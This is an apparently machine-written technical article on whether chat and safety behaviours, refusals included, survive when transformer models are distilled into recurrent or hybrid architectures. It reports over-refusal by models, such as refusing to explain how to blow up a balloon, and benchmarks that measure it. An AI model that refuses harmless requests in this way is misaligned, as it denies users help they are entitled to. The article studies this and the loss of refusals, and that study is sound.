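# Whether instruction-following and safety behaviors survive conversion to recurrent architectures

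## What is converted, and what could be lost?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Most are transformers, which alternate between attention layers that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that process each token's representation separately. Since the early 2020s, researchers have taken trained transformers, replaced some or all of the attention layers with recurrent layers, which need much less memory on long texts, and trained the result to imitate the original. This is usually called conversion or linearization. The original model is the teacher and the converted one is the student.

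Many teachers are chat models, which went through a separate round of training to follow instructions and decline harmful requests. Anyone converting such a model would want the student to keep these behaviors along with the teacher's other abilities, but it is not obvious that it does.

### Attention and its recurrent replacement

For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. To produce its output at position $t$, the layer takes the dot product of the current query $q_t$ with the key $k_i$ of every token so far, passes these scores through a softmax (which makes them positive and scales them to add up to one), and uses them as weights in an average of the values $v_i$. Leaving out a scaling constant,

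$$o_t = \frac{\sum_{i\le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_i)\, v_i}{\sum_{j\le t} \exp(q_t^\top k_j)}.$$

For every new token, the layer has to compare a new query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The model therefore stores the keys and values of the whole text in a "KV cache", which grows by the same amount with each token. For Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts the cache at 16.8 GB for a text of 128,000 tokens. That is about as much memory as the model's weights take up.

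A recurrent layer keeps no such record. It holds a block of numbers of fixed size, the state, which it updates with each token and from which it computes its output. The two designs are closer relatives than they look, as Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues showed in *Transformers are RNNs* (2020). Take the formula above, replace the exponential with the plain product $q_t^\top k_i$, and drop the denominator. The query no longer sits inside a nonlinear function, so it can come out of the sum:

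$$o_t = \sum_{i\le t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i\le t} v_i k_i^\top\Big) q_t = S_t\, q_t, \qquad S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top.$$

The matrix $S_t$ now holds everything the layer needs from earlier tokens, and its size does not depend on $t$. Each new token adds one term to $S_t$, and the layer can then discard that token's key and value.

Katharopoulos and colleagues passed queries and keys through a function called a feature map before multiplying them, so that the product could replace the exponential. The feature map that would reproduce the exponential exactly has infinitely many dimensions, so a state of finite size can only approximate softmax attention. The approximation can be bad. *The Mamba in the Llama* (Wang, Paliotta and colleagues, 2024) reports that simply removing the softmax from a trained transformer gives poor results.

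Current recurrent layers therefore do more than add. Gated DeltaNet, a common choice in recent conversions, shrinks the old state a little at each step and erases part of what the state already held under a key before writing the new value. Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM are other families, each with its own rules for how fast to forget and how strongly to write. The saving in memory is large in all of them. In a comparison at 1.5 billion parameters, *When to Think Fast and Slow?* (2026) gives a transformer's cache as 25.77 GB at 128,000 tokens and the combined state of 24 Mamba-2 layers as 26 MB at any length. (On very short texts the order can reverse, since a state has its full size from the first token.)

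Pure students, which have no softmax attention left, tend to be weak at retrieving an exact detail from far back in a long text, so many recipes produce hybrids instead. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) keeps every fourth attention layer, nine out of 36. *Effective Distillation to Hybrid xLSTM Architectures* (Hauzenberger, Schmidinger and colleagues, 2026) changes every layer, but each new layer still runs ordinary attention over the first four tokens and the last 512, alongside an xLSTM recurrence that covers the rest. Some well-known hybrids are not conversions. Qwen3.5 and Kimi Linear, for example, have three recurrent layers for each attention layer, according to *Joint KV-Cache and Recurrent-State Quantization in Hybrid Linear-Attention LLMs* (2026). Their developers trained them as hybrids from the start, so their post-training did not have to survive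 a change of architecture.

The main reason to convert a model is that training one from the start is expensive. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report that training a model with 32 billion parameters took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Pretraining took some 47 of those days and post-training nine. Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025), in *RADLADS*, converted a model with 72 billion parameters for less than $2,000, using less than 0.005% as much text as its teacher was trained on. Converted models can also run faster. The xLSTM students of Hauzenberger and colleagues generate text up to four times as fast as their teachers when the context is long. A developer who converts a model certainly avoids the 47 days of pretraining, but it is less clear whether they also avoid the nine days of post-training.

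### What post-training puts in

Pretraining teaches a model to continue text. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, stresses that a model at this stage does not follow instructions. Post-training then teaches it to do so, starting with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good answers.

Preference training comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and reinforcement learning then trains the chat model to give answers that the second model scores highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used this sequence for InstructGPT. Direct preference optimization (DPO) omits the second model and trains the chat model on pairs of answers, raising the probability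 of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

Safety training mostly happens in these same stages, with different data. For Llama 3, Meta's developers collected adversarial prompts, which the model should decline, and "borderline" prompts, which look similar but deserve a helpful answer. They used both in fine-tuning and again in DPO (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). They also tracked how often the model broke safety rules and how often it refused harmless prompts, because a model that refused everything would never break a rule but would be useless. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) reports that human-written refusals inflated a small language model's refusal rate, while refusals the model had generated itself did not.

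Safety data can be a small part of the data used for fine-tuning and preference training. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which follows the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 2.1 million fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies 10,957 of the examples and 2,203 of the pairs.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, give an example of what such data teaches. When asked "How do I blow up a house?", a model they had trained refused, saying it could not provide information on how to cause harm. It gave much the same apology to the harmless question "How do I blow up a balloon?", which is over-refusal. Over-refusal is common enough to have its own tests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that a model should answer and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

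A refusal also differs from a failure to answer. *Cannot or Should Not?* (2024) separates refusals because the model should not comply from refusals because it cannot. Conversion is likely to produce responses that are neither kind of refusal. A badly damaged student, for example, might respond to the house question with repetitive nonsense. That response wouldn't help anyone blow up a house, but it isn't a refusal, and a test that only counts harmful answers would score it as safe.

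### Conversion in four steps

Recipes differ a good deal in their details, but most follow roughly this order.

1. **Copy the weights.** The student starts with the teacher's MLPs, embeddings and output layer. The matrices that produced queries, keys and values in each attention layer become the starting point for the matching parts of the new recurrent layer. Parts with no counterpart in the teacher, such as the gates that control forgetting, start from random or preset values.
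2. **Match the hidden states.** Each recurrent layer trains separately to reproduce the output of the attention layer it replaces, usually by minimizing the squared difference between the two. The other weights stay frozen. A student at this point writes coherent text that is inaccurate and off the subject, Raje and colleagues observe, because small errors in each layer add up when the layers run together.
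3. **Match the output probabilities.** Now the student trains as one system to give the same probabilities for the next token as the teacher. This is distillation in the usual sense. Some recipes update all the weights here and others leave the MLPs frozen.
4. **Fine-tune, optionally.** Often this means more training on longer texts, without the teacher. A few recipes repeat parts of post-training.

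The third step needs a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and the standard choice is the KL divergence. For each possible next token $y$, multiply the teacher's probability by the logarithm of the ratio between the teacher's probability and the student's, then add up the results:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_y p_T(y)\,\ln\frac{p_T(y)}{p_S(y)}.$$

Suppose only two tokens can follow a harmful request: "Sorry", which opens a refusal, and "Sure", which opens a harmful answer. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.365 − 0.139 = 0.226. It would be zero if the probabilities were identical. Exchanging teacher and student in the formula gives 0.311 instead. Most recipes minimize the first version, but Raje and colleagues use the exchanged version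 in a final stage, where the student trains on text it generated itself.

Training minimizes the average of this quantity over all positions in the training text. If one position in ten thousand resembles the one in the example, these positions add only about 0.00002 to the average, even though the student begins a harmful answer at them four times as often as the teacher. A student can therefore have a very low average divergence and badly weakened refusals, at least if harmful requests are rare in the training text.

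### Knowledge, instructions and refusals

A student might keep or lose three things: knowledge, such as what gunpowder contains; instruction-following, such as replying in two sentences when the user asks for two; and safety behavior, which includes declining to help with the house and agreeing to help with the balloon. These overlap, since a model has to understand a request before it can decline it for the right reason, but a model can have some without the others. A pretrained model has only the knowledge. Preference training can make a model more pleasing without making it safer, because users sometimes prefer the harmful answer, as *Suan* (2026) points out.

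An experiment in *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) shows the separation more directly. It continued pretraining two copies of one checkpoint of Pythia, a small open model, for a final 500 million tokens, using general web text for one and safety-related text for the other. Both copies then went through the same post-training and learned its objective about equally well, but after DPO the copy trained on safety text scored higher on refusal. The experiment did not test conversion, but it shows that two models can perform similarly on the training objective and differ in what they refuse. A student that matches its teacher on tests of knowledge could differ from it in the same way.

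There are decent reasons to expect refusals to survive conversion. The student keeps most of the teacher's weights. Wang et al. and Goldstein et al. both suppose that most of a model's knowledge is stored in the MLPs, which their recipes freeze or train at a low learning rate, and perhaps the tendency to refuse is stored there too. Many harmful requests are also short. A ten-word question fits easily in a 512-token attention window and should fit in a recurrent state as well.

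However, attention is the only part of a transformer that acts across positions in the text, as Katharopoulos and colleagues note. When a model begins its reply to the question about the house, it has to draw on a representation that links "blow up" to "house" and not to "balloon". In the teacher, attention made that link. Conversion replaces all of the teacher's attention in a pure student and may replace most of it in a hybrid. The copied MLPs may therefore not receive the inputs on which the teacher's refusals depended.

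Long conversations add to the difficulty. Raje and colleagues explain that when a student produces a token its teacher would not have produced, that token alters the recurrent state and, through it, every later prediction. A student trained only on fixed texts has not been trained to recover from its own mistakes. Their evidence covers retrieval and mathematics, and it is an open question whether refusals drift in the same way.

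The text used for conversion may also weaken these behaviors. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026) converted models from the Qwen3 series using FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and they concede that the original models' instruction-following and alignment behaviors "may be diminished" as a result. They did not measure this effect, since they tested mainly commonsense reasoning and retrieval from long texts. They also say that all existing methods for converting transformers into hybrids share this shortcoming. That seems too sweeping, since Wang and colleagues had already included supervised fine-tuning and DPO in their method in 2024.

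## Which parts of a conversion recipe carry post-training over?

Chen and colleagues worried about their choice of text because their student was trained to imitate a chat model on educational web pages. How much this matters depends on which text a recipe uses and what the student has to predict on that text. Wang and colleagues, Goldstein and colleagues, and Hauzenberger and colleagues all converted instruction-tuned models, but they made very different choices about both.

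### Chat answers, web text and merged experts

Wang and colleagues used no pretraining text. They relied on the copied MLPs for knowledge and set out to redo only the fine-tuning and preference training. Their main teachers were two chat models, Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They took prompts from the chat datasets UltraChat and UltraFeedback, had the teacher answer them, and trained the student on the answers with the MLPs frozen. Then, with all weights trainable, they fine-tuned the student on three instruction datasets (GenQA, Infinity Instruct and OpenHermes 2.5) and finished with DPO. The whole process used about 20 billion tokens.

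Goldstein and colleagues converted the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters. Their standard recipe uses no chat data, only text from DCLM, a large web-text dataset. The conversion needs 350 to 700 million tokens, including 100 million for matching hidden states. They then train all the weights at roughly the teacher's final pretraining learning rate, to avoid disturbing the MLPs too much.

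Other teams also convert on general text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) reuse Goldstein's pipeline in *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) uses a two-stage recipe on OpenWebText. In *Attention Editing* (2026), all the training data have the format of pretraining text and the loss does not single out answers, so the tokens of any refusal in the data would count no more than those of the question before it.

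Recipes can also use general text to choose which attention layers a hybrid keeps. Li and colleagues scored each layer's importance after a small amount of training on generic text. Chen and colleagues replaced one layer at a time, measured how far recall and commonsense reasoning fell, and kept the quarter of the layers that mattered most for recall relative to commonsense reasoning. Either method would probably give a low score to a layer that mattered mainly for refusals, and the recipe would then replace that layer.

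Hauzenberger and colleagues used instruction data, but divided it by subject. For each of two teachers, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they trained four students on about five billion tokens apiece: one on mathematics, one on science and engineering (STEM), one on code, and one on chat and instruction-following. At first only the newly added gates and feature maps trained, and then all the weights did. Finally they averaged the four "experts" into one model,

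$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\,\theta_i = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_0), \qquad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1,$$

where $\theta_0$ stands for the weights from which all four experts started. The second form shows what averaging does to inherited behavior. Weights that no expert changed come through intact, but a change that only the chat expert made shrinks by the factor $\lambda_{\text{chat}}$. That factor was 0.10 for the Llama student and 0.25 for the Qwen student.

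A tenth of the weight change does not necessarily produce a tenth of the behavior. The merged Llama student followed instructions better than the chat expert did on its own. But Hauzenberger et al. chose the factors partly through small benchmark sweeps, which can preserve refusals only if one of the benchmarks measures them.

| | Wang and colleagues | Goldstein and colleagues | Hauzenberger and colleagues |
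|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | Teacher's answers to chat prompts, then instruction data and preference pairs | DCLM web text | Math, STEM, code and chat data |
| Tokens | About 20 billion | 350–700 million | About 20 billion (5 billion per expert) |
| Frozen at first | MLPs | Everything except the new recurrent layers | Everything except the new gates and feature maps |
| Frozen later | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
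| Last stage | DPO | Longer texts, without the teacher | Averaging the experts |

### Text and teacher as competing targets

Wang's and Hauzenberger's recipes use nearly the same loss. With $y_t$ for the token that actually comes next in the text, it is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \Big[-a\,\ln p_S(y_t \mid y_{<t}) \;+\; b\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \,\|\, p_S)\Big].$$

The part weighted by $a$ is cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for training language models, which falls when the student gives more probability to the token in the text. The part weighted by $b$ is a divergence that pulls the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. Wang and colleagues set $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$ while the student learns from the teacher's answers. Hauzenberger and colleagues set $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, and they compute the divergence over only the top 256 tokens so they can store the teacher's probabilities in advance.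 Goldstein's recipe uses $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ while the student matches the teacher's output probabilities, then $a = 1$ and $b = 0$ for the final training on longer texts.

These weights suggest that the teacher counts for little in Wang's and Hauzenberger's recipes. Whether it does depends on who wrote the text. Suppose that in a certain context the next token in the training text follows the probabilities $q$. Apart from a constant, the average loss there is $-\sum_y \big(a\,q(y) + b\,p_T(y)\big)\ln p_S(y)$, which is lowest when

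$$p_S = \frac{a\,q + b\,p_T}{a+b}.$$

In the first stage of Wang's recipe, the teacher generated the answers. If it sampled them from its own probabilities, then $q = p_T$, and the student with the lowest loss is an exact copy of the teacher for any choice of $a$ and $b$. Hauzenberger's text comes from public datasets, so the lowest-loss student's probabilities are a 9:1 mix of the text's and the teacher's. If a teacher opens its reply to some harmful request with "Sorry" 90% of the time, and replies to such requests in the training text never open that way, that student would open with "Sorry" 9% of the time.

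A short training run would not reach that point, particularly at a low learning rate. Hauzenberger et al. used a very low one for the Qwen student (0.0000007, against 0.00001 for Llama). The formula also implies that if the text contained more refusals than the teacher gives, the student would become more cautious than its teacher.

Hauzenberger and colleagues tested the choice of weights by converting the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 2.5 billion tokens with different values of $a$ and $b$. Raising $b$ kept the student closer to its teacher but made it worse at predicting the text. With $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.1$, cross-entropy was about as low as it was without the teacher, and the divergence was far smaller. They also wanted to keep the divergence small because earlier research had found that models forget more abilities when fine-tuning moves their probabilities further.

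They also report that training on the divergence alone gave worse results, even on the teacher's original training data, and conclude that this constrains the student too much. That conclusion is sensible if the aim is a capable model. But cross-entropy is a poor guide to whether a student has preserved a particular teacher's behavior, because the student can lower it by departing from the teacher. The experiment shows that a student drifts when it is no longer trained to match the teacher. It doesn't show whether refusals would be lost too, because it used a base model, which had no trained refusals.

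By this reasoning, the step in which Goldstein's student matches the teacher's probabilities has the most faithful loss, because the teacher is the only target. The student then trains on longer texts without the teacher, though for only 100 million tokens. Goldstein et al. later found that they could largely avoid this stage by using texts of 4,096 tokens instead of 512 while the teacher was still present. That version looks safer for converting a chat model.

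### Contexts the training text never reaches

A faithful loss only helps on the text where it applies. The average divergence during training is

$$\bar D = \sum_c f(c)\,D(c),$$

where $f(c)$ is the share of positions in the text that have context $c$, and $D(c)$ is the divergence between teacher and student there. If a context never occurs, $f(c)$ is zero, and the student can do anything at all in that context without changing the average.

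Errors in rare contexts are nearly as hard to see in the average KL divergence, even when they are much larger than in the earlier example of "Sorry" and "Sure". If one token in 100,000 falls where the teacher would refuse, and the student matches the teacher everywhere else but is off by 5 nats there, the average rises by only 5/100,000, or 0.00005. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the formula uses natural logarithms.) But if the teacher is practically certain to open with a refusal, the divergence there is about $-\ln p_S(\text{refusal})$, so an error of 5 nats means the student's probability of refusing is about $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%.

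No one would notice such a rise in a loss curve. For comparison, Wang and colleagues report a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) of 2.02 for Zephyr and 2.09 for a student that kept half of Zephyr's attention layers. That difference is about 0.034 nats per token, several hundred times as large as the rise here, and they regarded that student as a success.

Training might still correct the error. If Goldstein's student trains on 500 million tokens to match the teacher's probabilities, about 5,000 of them would fall in refusal contexts at this rate. Each update uses some 49,000 tokens, so one of these would appear in about every second update. A large error on a token also produces a large correction, so a student that began this badly would probably improve. Training text with no refusals at all is more worrying. Goldstein et al. do not say how often DCLM contains text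 resembling a chat model declining a request. Web pages discuss crime and weapons, but they are rarely formatted as conversations with an assistant.

The main argument against this worry is that a student uses the same weights for harmful requests as for other text. A layer that links "blow up" to "house" in a user's question does much the same in a news report about a demolition. If a recurrent layer learns to reproduce the attention layer's output on news reports, it should come close on the user's question too. The student also starts from the teacher's weights, so it is likely to behave similarly to the teacher in contexts that training didn't cover. Studies of distillation have also found traits that pass from teacher to student through data on unrelated subjects.

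A good deal of post-training can survive conversion without any chat data. Goldstein's 7B student was converted using only web text, and it still kept about four-fifths of its teacher's instruction-following score when Hauzenberger and colleagues tested it.

The generalization is uneven, however. Goldstein and colleagues report that the same student scored 68.2% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, while its teacher scored 71.7%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the student scored 61.4% and the teacher 85.9%. Some of that loss may come from the limited memory of a recurrent state rather than from the training text. But a student can evidently stay close to its teacher when it picks an answer from a list and fall well behind when it has to write one, so refusals, which a model also has to write, could degrade even if multiple-choice scores hold up.

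### When the choice of text made a difference

Goldstein and colleagues found that conversion on web text alone did not preserve the post-trained behavior of a Qwen3 reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. When they used only DCLM, a web-text dataset, the student fell into repetitive loops while reasoning. When they replaced 10% of the DCLM text with OpenThoughts, a dataset of worked reasoning, the loops disappeared and the student produced a reasonable chain of thought.

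This suggests that a modest amount of the right text can restore a behavior, but the same may not hold for refusals. Goldstein et al. knew what text to add because looping is obvious to anyone who reads the output. A lost refusal doesn't show up until someone makes a harmful request.

Looping may also have a second cause. Raje and colleagues found that students trained on fixed text could lapse into repetition or unrelated prose during long answers, which they attribute to the lack of training on the student's own output. But OpenThoughts is also fixed text, and training on it stopped the looping in Goldstein's student, so the choice of text must have been at least part of the problem.

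Training text can also introduce unwanted behavior. When Goldstein and colleagues tried some custom datasets for the training on longer texts, the student used "more and more adjectives" as its answers went on, and they could not explain why. The teacher is absent at this stage, so the result fits the pattern in Hauzenberger's experiment with the loss weights, but a single anecdote is weak evidence.

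*Attention Editing* reports that the student model was often hard to train when more of the data was complex mathematics, code and reasoning, but performed worse when too much of it was easy text. The recipe therefore starts with mostly general text and raises the share of reasoning data over time. For the same reason, a developer who wants to add refusals to the data might do better to add them late, once the new layers work.

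Hauzenberger and colleagues also compared their merged students with "generalists", which trained on a mixture of all four subjects for the same total of 20 billion tokens. The merged Llama student solved 54% of 500 competition math problems, compared with 37% for the generalist. It was also better at code and at following instructions. They attribute this to the generalist receiving fewer updates on the specialized data that matter for these tests.

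Their own list of datasets makes this hard to accept as it stands. Each subject gets five billion tokens in the generalist's mixture, a quarter of the total and the same amount each expert had. The datasets within each quarter differ somewhat, which may account for some of the gap. Averaging itself may also help. Where the experts' changes disagree, they partly cancel, which leaves the merged model closer to the weights it inherited from the teacher. If that is what happened, refusals would benefit even if no expert had trained on them. Hauzenberger et al. did not test this explanation.

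### Kept from the teacher or trained in afterwards

A student might behave well because conversion preserved the teacher's behavior or because later training taught it to. These two cases can look identical on a chat benchmark, but they differ in their consequences for safety, because new training on chat data teaches whatever the data contain, which may not include the teacher's refusals.

Wang and colleagues' recipe does both. When the student learns from the teacher's answers, it copies. When it trains on instruction datasets, it learns from someone else's answers, and the teacher plays no part. DPO is a mixture. For a prompt $x$ with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training maximizes

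$$\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{p_S(y_w\mid x)}{p_T(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{p_S(y_l\mid x)}{p_T(y_l\mid x)}\right),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ and $\beta$ is a constant that limits how far the student moves. Ordinarily the model in the denominators, the reference model, is a copy of the student from just before DPO. Wang et al. used the original teacher, and they believe they were the first to use DPO for distillation.

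If the student gives both answers the same probabilities as the teacher does, the expression in parentheses is zero and $\sigma$ is one half. That is below the maximum, so training makes the student favor $y_w$ more strongly than the teacher did. The push is strongest on pairs where conversion has made the student favor $y_w$ less strongly than the teacher does, because the expression is negative there. DPO in this form can therefore repair damage from conversion, but it also changes behavior that was never damaged. The student will refuse harmful requests more than its teacher if the preferred answers in the pairs are refusals, and less if they are helpful answers.

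Wang and colleagues measured what each stage contributed, using Zephyr as the teacher and MT-Bench, on which GPT-4 grades chat answers out of ten. A student that kept half its attention layers scored 5.55 after learning from the teacher's answers. Fine-tuning alone raised the score to 5.61, and DPO alone lowered it to 5.42. The student gained about one point, reaching 6.69, only when it received both.

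Most of the score was there before that. In another run, Wang et al. started the Mamba layers from random values instead of the teacher's attention weights, kept the rest of the recipe the same, and got a student that scored 1.04. That student also did no better than guessing on MMLU, so it was broken in general, not just at chat. Still, the result shows that repeating post-training can't replace a good transfer of the teacher's weights.

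Goldstein et al. also tried random starting values and found the results worse yet "surprisingly reasonable". Their results probably differ from Wang's because their recipe first trains each recurrent layer to match the attention layer it replaces, so a layer can relearn much of what it did not inherit. Wang's recipe has no such step. When Goldstein et al. left it out, the student was much weaker, and longer training did not make up for it.

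The same difference probably explains why the two teams disagree about freezing the MLPs. In Wang's first stage, freezing them lowered the perplexity of a student with half its attention from 9.1 to 2.09. Goldstein and colleagues found that freezing the MLPs and embeddings during distillation made the student significantly worse, and they suspect that the MLPs need to adapt to the way the recurrent layers arrange information. Hauzenberger and colleagues also got their best results by training everything, and the student moved hardly any further from its teacher than it did with frozen MLPs.

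The MLPs seem to need protection only until the new layers work, and should then be free to change. If the tendency to refuse is stored in the MLPs, all three recipes allow it to change for much of the training, and the recipe that never shows the student a chat prompt does nothing directly to preserve it.

In some conversions, the student inherits its weights from one model and imitates another. The two models may not refuse the same requests, so it is unclear whose behavior the student should keep. Wang and colleagues later took the starting weights for their 3B and 8B students from smaller Llama models but used the much larger Llama-3.1-70B as the teacher. Goldstein and colleagues made one 7B student using a 72B teacher. Raje and colleagues kept the original model as the teacher because they wanted to recover what conversion had lost, not add abilities the original never had.

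### Refusals in the conversion data

None of the three teams names a dataset meant to teach or preserve refusals. Goldstein's recipe uses DCLM and adds OpenThoughts for the reasoning model. Hauzenberger and colleagues list every dataset and the part of it they used, with the labels math, code, STEM, multiple-choice questions, general, chat and instruction-following. The Llama student's chat expert trained first on a mix of 90% text labeled general and only 10% labeled chat, then on chat data alone. The Olmo 3 recipe, by contrast, includes the safety dataset CoCoNot.

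Wang et al.'s data are the most likely to contain refusals by accident. Large chat datasets tend to include some harmful prompts, which the teacher would have refused in its usual way when it wrote the answers. The student would then have learned those refusals. The instruction datasets used next may not contain such refusals, because the teacher did not write their answers. Wang et al. do not say how many refusals any of these datasets contain.

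Adding refusals would be cheap in any recipe where the teacher responds to prompts, because the developer would only have to supply the prompts. Raje and colleagues go furthest in this direction. Their last stage, in which the student trains on its own answers, minimizes

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_S(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_T(\cdot\mid x, y_{<t})\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the student's answer, $H$ tokens long. The answers start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to 32,000. With this method a converted Qwen3-4B solved 92% of a set of competition math problems in its thinking mode, against 96.4% for its teacher, without any fine-tuning on written solutions. A skill that owes a lot to post-training came back almost completely on the kind of prompt that Raje et al. had used.

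The method should suit refusals well, because this version of the divergence heavily penalizes outputs that the student produces but the teacher almost never would. Suppose the teacher opens with "Sorry" 99.99% of the time and "Sure" 0.01% of the time, while the student opens with "Sorry" 60% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. The usual divergence is 0.51, but exchanging student and teacher, as in the formula above, raises it to 3.01. The student would also be trained to continue from its own mistakes, such as an answer that has already begun with "Sure".

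Raje and colleagues' prompts come from mathematics datasets, artificial retrieval tasks and Dolly-15K, a general set of instructions. A developer could add a few thousand harmful prompts, along with harmless ones that resemble them, so that the student relearns both when to refuse and when to help. The student would learn from the teacher's responses, including any mistakes, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon.

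## Do converted models chat and follow instructions as well as their teachers?

When another language model grades the answers, some converted students score far below their teachers and others score above them. The results are more consistent when a program checks whether an answer meets its instructions. In three studies from 2025 and 2026, every student scored lower than its teacher on these checks. The best kept about 90% of the teacher's score, and the weakest less than half.

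### What the tests reward

MT-Bench consists of 80 questions on subjects such as writing, reasoning and coding, each with a follow-up. A strong language model scores the answers from 1 to 10. AlpacaEval 2 has no follow-ups. GPT-4 Turbo picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, one from the model being tested and one from GPT-4, which gives a win rate against GPT-4. Language model judges tend to favor long answers, so AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long.

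IFEval uses short programs, not a judge, to check whether an answer meets the requirements in its prompt, such as a minimum number of words, a ban on commas or a particular format. A dull or mistaken answer passes if it has the right form. A model that ignores the requirements will also meet some of them by luck, so a low score may reflect almost no skill.

The prompts in all three tests are mostly ordinary requests that a model should answer, so the scores are evidence of how well a student chats, not of whether it still refuses harmful requests.

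### Chat scores with less attention

Wang and colleagues converted the same two teachers several times, keeping fewer attention layers each time. All the students below went through the full recipe, including DPO. The AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled win rates in percent.

| Attention layers kept | Llama-3, MT-Bench | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Zephyr, MT-Bench | Zephyr, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
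| All (the teacher) | 8.00 | 22.90 | 7.34 | 13.20 |
| 50% | 7.35 | 29.61 | 7.31 | 20.66 |
| 25% | 6.86 | 25.85 | 7.03 | 17.16 |
| 12.5% | 6.46 | 20.76 | 6.40 | 15.32 |
| None | 5.64 | 14.49 | – | – |

The pure student has Mamba-2 layers and the others have Mamba layers, but this difference probably matters little. When Wang and colleagues tried both kinds on Llama-3, MT-Bench scores differed by at most 0.12.

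MT-Bench scores fall with each reduction in the number of attention layers. With half its attention layers kept, the Zephyr student scores almost the same as its teacher, but the Llama-3 student scores 0.65 points below its own.

On AlpacaEval, the same Llama-3 student's win rate is 6.7 percentage points higher than its teacher's. The standard error of each win rate is about 1.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be chance. The results are odder for the Zephyr student that keeps an eighth of its attention layers, which scores almost a point below its teacher on MT-Bench but has a higher win rate on AlpacaEval.

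The Llama-3 student leads its teacher by 6.7 points with length control and by 4.1 without it, so longer answers don't explain the gain.

MT-Bench's follow-up questions could show whether recurrent layers lose information from earlier turns. The Llama-3 student that kept half its attention layers scored 7.82 on opening questions and 6.88 on follow-ups, a gap of 0.94. The gap was 1.41 with 25% of attention layers and 0.90 with 12.5%, so it does not grow steadily as attention layers are removed. Wang and colleagues give no separate scores for the teacher to compare with these, so there is little sign here of a memory problem, at least in conversations this short.

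The recurrent layers contribute to these scores, since a student can't chat using only its remaining attention layers. When Wang and colleagues removed half of Zephyr's attention layers without replacing them and then trained the model in the same way, it scored 1.01 on MT-Bench.

### How much of the score comes from the teacher

A student that beats its teacher has presumably learned something that it didn't get by imitation. The obvious candidates in Wang's recipe are fine-tuning and DPO. In the ablation on Zephyr, the two together raised the MT-Bench score of the student with half the attention layers from 5.55 to 6.69. Students with a quarter of the attention layers scored 5.01 after imitation alone, 4.97 with only fine-tuning added, 4.84 with only DPO added, and 6.10 with both.

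However, the half-attention student in the table scores 7.31, not 6.69. The published recipes differ mainly in that the ablation used one instruction dataset, OpenHermes 2.5, and the final student used three. The AlpacaEval win rate also rose, from 14.11% to 20.66%. If the extra data caused this increase, it added about 6.5 percentage points, nearly as much as the final student's 7.5-point lead over Zephyr.

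MT-Bench scores start at 1, so the final student is 6.31 points above the bottom of the scale. Imitation alone produced 4.55 of those points, or 72%. By this rough count, most of the student's ability to chat came from imitating the teacher, but it caught up with the teacher only after later training.

A later set of students gives some support to this reading. Wang and colleagues converted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 70B model as the teacher, and the chat results for these students list no DPO. Without this preference training, the students with half the attention layers scored slightly below the original 8B model on both MT-Bench (7.7 for Mamba and 7.6 for Mamba-2, compared with 8.0) and AlpacaEval (about 19% for both, compared with 20.9%). The comparison isn't clean, because the teacher and the training data had also changed.

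DPO is especially likely to raise an AlpacaEval score because GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, the preference data for the Zephyr students, and a model from the same family judges AlpacaEval. Zephyr had already been trained with DPO on this dataset, so its students got a second round. They could score higher than Zephyr on AlpacaEval and still be worse at other things.

### The 2026 re-test

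Hauzenberger and colleagues tested two earlier students alongside their own. They used GPT-5.1 as the judge for MT-Bench and added IFEval, which Wang's chat evaluation did not include. Each cell gives the teacher's score, then the student's, then the recovery rate.

| Student | Teacher | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' Mamba-2 hybrid, half attention | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.77 → 0.52 (68%) | 5.50 → 3.97 (72%) |
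| Goldstein and colleagues' QRWKV7, no attention | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.74 → 0.59 (80%) | 5.20 → 3.96 (76%) |
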